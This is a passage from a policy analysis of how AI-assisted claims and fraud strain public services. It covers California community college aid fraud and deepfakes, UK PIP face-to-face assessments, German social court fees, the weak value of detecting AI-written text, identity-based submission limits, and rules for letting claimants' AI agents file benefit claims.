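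Both estimates depend on an assumption about how much each blocked applicant would have received. If we multiply California's 1.2 million fake applications in 2024 by the top Pell grant of $7,400, we get almost $9 billion in "prevented" fraud, hundreds of times what thieves are known to have kept that year. Recorded losses are too low because they omit undetected fraud, but they don't depend on such an assumption.

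### Applying the arms race test

California's college fraud comes closer to an arms race than the benefit frauds described earlier, because both sides have changed their methods more than once. Some thieves posed as people the identity check didn't cover, such as those under 18, and others took over former students' accounts. Colleges added video interviews for suspicious applicants, and some thieves then used deepfakes, AI-altered video that puts another face over their own.

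Thieves also respond quickly when a college relaxes a rule. The Los Angeles district let homeless students apply without an address and soon received thousands of applications from people who said they were homeless.

Both sides are also putting in more effort. Colleges pay for software and staff reviews. Some thieves now complete one or two courses in their first term, then sign up for a full load and disappear with a larger payment. AI may do much of the coursework, but the thief still has to wait several months for the money. Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) recommends checking attendance before releasing money. This works well against thieves who want the money quickly, but less well against those who complete courses first.

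The evidence that each side's gains are temporary is mixed. Fake applications halved after identity proofing arrived in 2024, but losses reached a record a year later. Thieves seem to have learned to beat the check, though they may have skipped it, since it was optional. Losses fell after the new filters arrived in 2025 and had not climbed back by March 2026. They were just under $700,000 that month, slightly above the average for the previous two months, but the difference is too small to show a new trend.

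Thieves and colleges seemed to be in an arms race until early 2025, and the colleges have been ahead since. The mandatory identity check, due to start in July 2026, will be a better test because thieves can't decline it. Attempts also seem to have fallen in some places. The Los Rios district around Sacramento suspected fraud in 64% of applications in early 2025 and about 12% in spring 2026. Thieves may have given up or moved to colleges with weaker checks.

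Not all of these applicants needed to adapt. In March 2025 the Department of Education's inspector general warned of student aid forms that used the details of unrelated parents. The office's later report, *Potential Fraud Involving FAFSA from Dependent Students with Unusual Parent Data*, found that the pattern had continued. About 12,000 student identities shared fewer than 2,000 parent identities, an average of about six students per parent. A simple comparison of records could expose this, however realistic each form looked.

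Prosecutors are pursuing the people behind the applications. By November 2026 the FBI had 47 investigations and knew of 830,000 fraudulent aid accounts that had been used to steal more than $130 million, ABC News reports. The Justice Department had announced charges against five people. Investigators learned of one defendant, who has pleaded not guilty, from a roommate who said the defendant had tried to recruit him. Filters can't replace that kind of tip, but such tips are rare compared with the number of fake accounts.

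The colleges' experience and the pandemic unemployment fraud are most relevant to benefits that people can claim and receive without meeting anyone, and much less relevant to PIP.

### More PIP assessments in person

Britain plans to raise the share of face-to-face assessments for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, from about 6% to 30%. AI weakens this kind of check least. The government says it is restoring face-to-face assessments that stopped during the pandemic, after its predecessor signed contracts requiring 80% of assessments to be remote. It doesn't give AI as the reason.

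Lyon and Alencar argue that without direct observation, assessments rely too much on how well claimants express themselves. This is a good argument for meeting more claimants in person, and it applies to honest claimants who express themselves badly as well as to those who exaggerate. However, 70% of assessments would still not be in person, and a claimant can have a chatbot open during a phone call. In November 2024, 77% of assessments were by phone or video, and assessors decided another 18% from the papers alone, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP face to face assessments seriously reduce success rates*.

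The DWP could get more from the 30% by picking people at random from those with little outside evidence. No claimant could then be sure of avoiding a meeting, and people with thorough medical records would rarely have to travel. It would also need to keep exceptions. Claimants can already ask for another type of assessment as a reasonable adjustment for their disability, according to Benefits and Work's *Greater proportion of PIP face to face assessments planned*. GB News' *DWP confirms major change to PIP in move impacting four million Britons* reports that Fazilet Hadi of the charity Disability Rights UK told The Independent she was concerned about the physical and emotional effects of the increase in face-to-face reviews.

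Under the plan, the DWP will also free up assessors by waiting longer between reviews of existing PIP awards, as Benefits and Work's *Fewer PIP reviews, more WCA reassessments, more face to face* explains. A better first assessment can't find people who later fail to report an improvement in their condition, the main source of PIP fraud in the latest official estimate, but regular reviews can. The DWP may therefore become better at judging new claims while missing more of this fraud. Fewer reviews would at least spare people with permanent conditions a good deal of anxiety.

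### Court fees and AI for judges

Governments responded in 56% of the cases of AI-assisted requests that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with limited or non-binding measures such as guidance on using AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests.

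Germany's social courts face a similar choice about whether to keep proceedings free. Hesse's higher social court, the Hessisches Landessozialgericht, suggests reconsidering the policy. It argues that claimants have no financial reason not to sue, so judges have to decide hopeless and occasionally absurd cases. Other German courts charge fees and offer legal aid to people who can't afford them. The court says fees would also raise lawyers' pay for benefit cases, and more lawyers could then talk clients out of suits they would lose.

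The point about lawyers is persuasive, but a fee would probably save less work than the court hopes. Cases have risen most among people on basic income support, who would usually be poor enough for legal aid. German legal aid also normally requires a reasonable prospect of success, so a judge would have to look at the case before deciding whether to grant it. People just above the income limit would have to risk their own money, even if their cases were strong.

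Hesse's court also wants to use AI itself, and suggests software that could register cases, check claimants' income and assets, reduce long submissions to the essential facts and verify citations. Citation checking is the safest place to start, because a judge can confirm in a minute whether a ruling exists. Summaries are riskier. If the summary of a 60-page submission omits the one sentence about an eviction date, the judge may never know that the case was urgent.

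Some of the people bringing the extra cases may need better advice more than a deterrent. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the German judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, says chatbots sometimes tell people to seek an urgent court order before they have even applied to the job centre. The chatbots also often fail to mention that people must register as unemployed to receive unemployment benefit. The association proposes assisted online access to the courts. A form could check whether the person has applied for the benefit and, if not, tell them where to do so. That would prevent premature cases and bring claimants closer to getting the money, without charging anyone.

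The social court in Frankfurt is already trying something similar with human staff. Claimants can video-call a court employee, who writes down their application. This takes staff time, but an employee who asks the right questions at the start may save a judge several rounds of letters.

### Why detecting AI-written text helps little

An agency might prefer to flag AI-written claims for closer examination, but people are not very good at recognising such text. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reviews experiments in which readers relied on misleading cues and showed modest, widely varying accuracy. In other experiments, readers judged the same content less accurate when it had an AI label, whether or not it was true. A claimant with a correct account could therefore lose credibility just because an official suspected that a chatbot wrote it.

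Even a perfect detector of AI use wouldn't help agencies find fraud much, because honest people use AI too. If 2% of claims were fraudulent and half of both honest and fraudulent claimants used AI, 2% of the flagged claims would be fraudulent, the same share as among all claims. If 80% of fraudulent claimants but only 50% of honest ones used AI, the share would rise to just 3.2%.

The honest claimants harmed by a rule against AI text would often be those who most need help with writing. The German judges' association says chatbots can help people whose language difficulties keep them from describing their circumstances properly. The rule would take that help away, while a confident writer could still exaggerate without any software.

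Asking claimants to disclose their use of AI has the same limitation. Naito notes that nobody can verify disclosure on a large scale, so the agency would have to review every claim as though AI might have written it. Agencies know little about how people apply, so disclosure could still be useful for research if the answer had no effect on the claim.

Officials can use text more productively by checking it for specific problems, such as a citation of an invented ruling, which is an error whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Identical personal details in 200 claims suggest copying, but similar phrasing alone may only mean that 200 people used the same chatbot. If an answer conflicts with a medical letter, the official can ask the claimant about it.

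### Limits tied to a verified identity

An agency can also limit requests without judging their content, by verifying who files each one and capping how many each person may file. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments plan how to introduce digital identity for their most exposed services. They also recommend identifying vulnerable services and clarifying which responses are legal before a surge begins.

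Naito gives a mathematical reason to prefer limits to hiring alone. If $V$ is the number of submissions, $L$ the time each takes to review and $C$ the review time available, an office can keep up only if

$$V \times L \le C.$$

If the workload $V \times L$ grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity $C$ delays the overload by only about 2.6 years, because $\ln 2/\ln 1.3 \approx 2.6$. A limit on submissions stops $V$ from growing, so the workload can grow only if the review time per submission, $L$, increases.

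This argument is stronger for courts than for PIP, which already allows only one claim per person at a time. The number of people who could claim PIP is also limited, so growth of 30% a year would have to end fairly soon. Naito developed the model for areas such as patents, litigation and academic publishing, and assumed its parameter ranges.

Naito would also score submissions on features that software can count, such as length and number of references. Submissions above the office's limit would wait, with the waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. For benefits, this could be cruel to someone with several illnesses, who may have hundreds of pages of records, or someone facing eviction, who can't wait. Naito acknowledges problems of timely access and unequal burdens. A fairer version would limit repeated applications about the same decision and exempt anything containing new evidence,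 although an official would have to check whether the evidence was new.

The identity check can also be difficult for legitimate applicants. The federal student aid check requires a government document and a phone or tablet with a camera. Applicants who are blind, have a tremor or share a phone may struggle with it. California's colleges delayed their mandatory check partly because they had trouble verifying students under 18, who can't create ID.me accounts.

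Exempting these groups from the check altogether is risky, as the Los Angeles district found. Giving them a different check would be better. A homeless applicant could ask a shelter worker to confirm their identity, and someone who can't use a camera could see an official at home or at a local library. Federal Student Aid's guidance describes a university that prefers to check documents in person but offers a secure video call to students who can't attend. Each alternative takes staff time, so an agency should count that time when it decides whether to introduce a digital check.

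The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* describes an audit that will examine whether the colleges' fraud tools could shut out legitimate students and how those students can prove who they are. Every agency that introduces such tools should collect the same information from the first day.

### Blocking claimants' agents or admitting them

Agents such as Muse and Dots are harder for identity checks to handle, because the applicant can be a real person who has chosen to let software apply. A ban would be hard to enforce, since an agent that works through an ordinary browser with the claimant's password is difficult to distinguish from the claimant. Products that follow the rules would identify themselves and stop, but others would continue and hide that they are software. Tests that look for unnatural typing or clicking could also flag disabled people who control a computer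 with assistive software.

Boston's city government is trying a different approach, according to the Burnes Center at Northeastern University. The city's chief information officer is leading an experiment that would give agents some access, with safeguards. At present, agents often read web pages meant for people and guess how a service works. Boston is building a layer it controls between agents and the city's systems, so that agents can get reliable information.

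This is sensible for information, where a mistake is usually easy to correct. A benefit claim would need stricter rules:

- The claimant proves their identity and authorises a particular agent to prepare a particular claim.
- The agent identifies itself and sends the answers in a fixed format.
- The claimant reads the finished claim and confirms it before the agency accepts it.
- The claimant can withdraw the authorisation at any time.

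The third rule matters most, because it gives the claimant a chance to catch anything the agent invented. It won't always work, since many people confirm long forms without reading them. The agency could reduce this risk by showing the few answers that matter most to the decision and asking about each one separately.

An official channel would make applying easier, so it could bring in more weak claims, as the PIP website did. An agency with a long queue might reasonably start with renewals, changes of address and benefits it can check against records, and leave first disability claims until it has more assessors. It would also have to keep its phone and paper routes open for people who don't want to use an agent.

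The channel would give the agency a record of which software prepared each claim, which it now lacks. If one product told thousands of people that a diagnosis alone qualifies them for PIP, or wrongly left the same piece of evidence out of their claims, officials could see the pattern and ask the developer to fix it.
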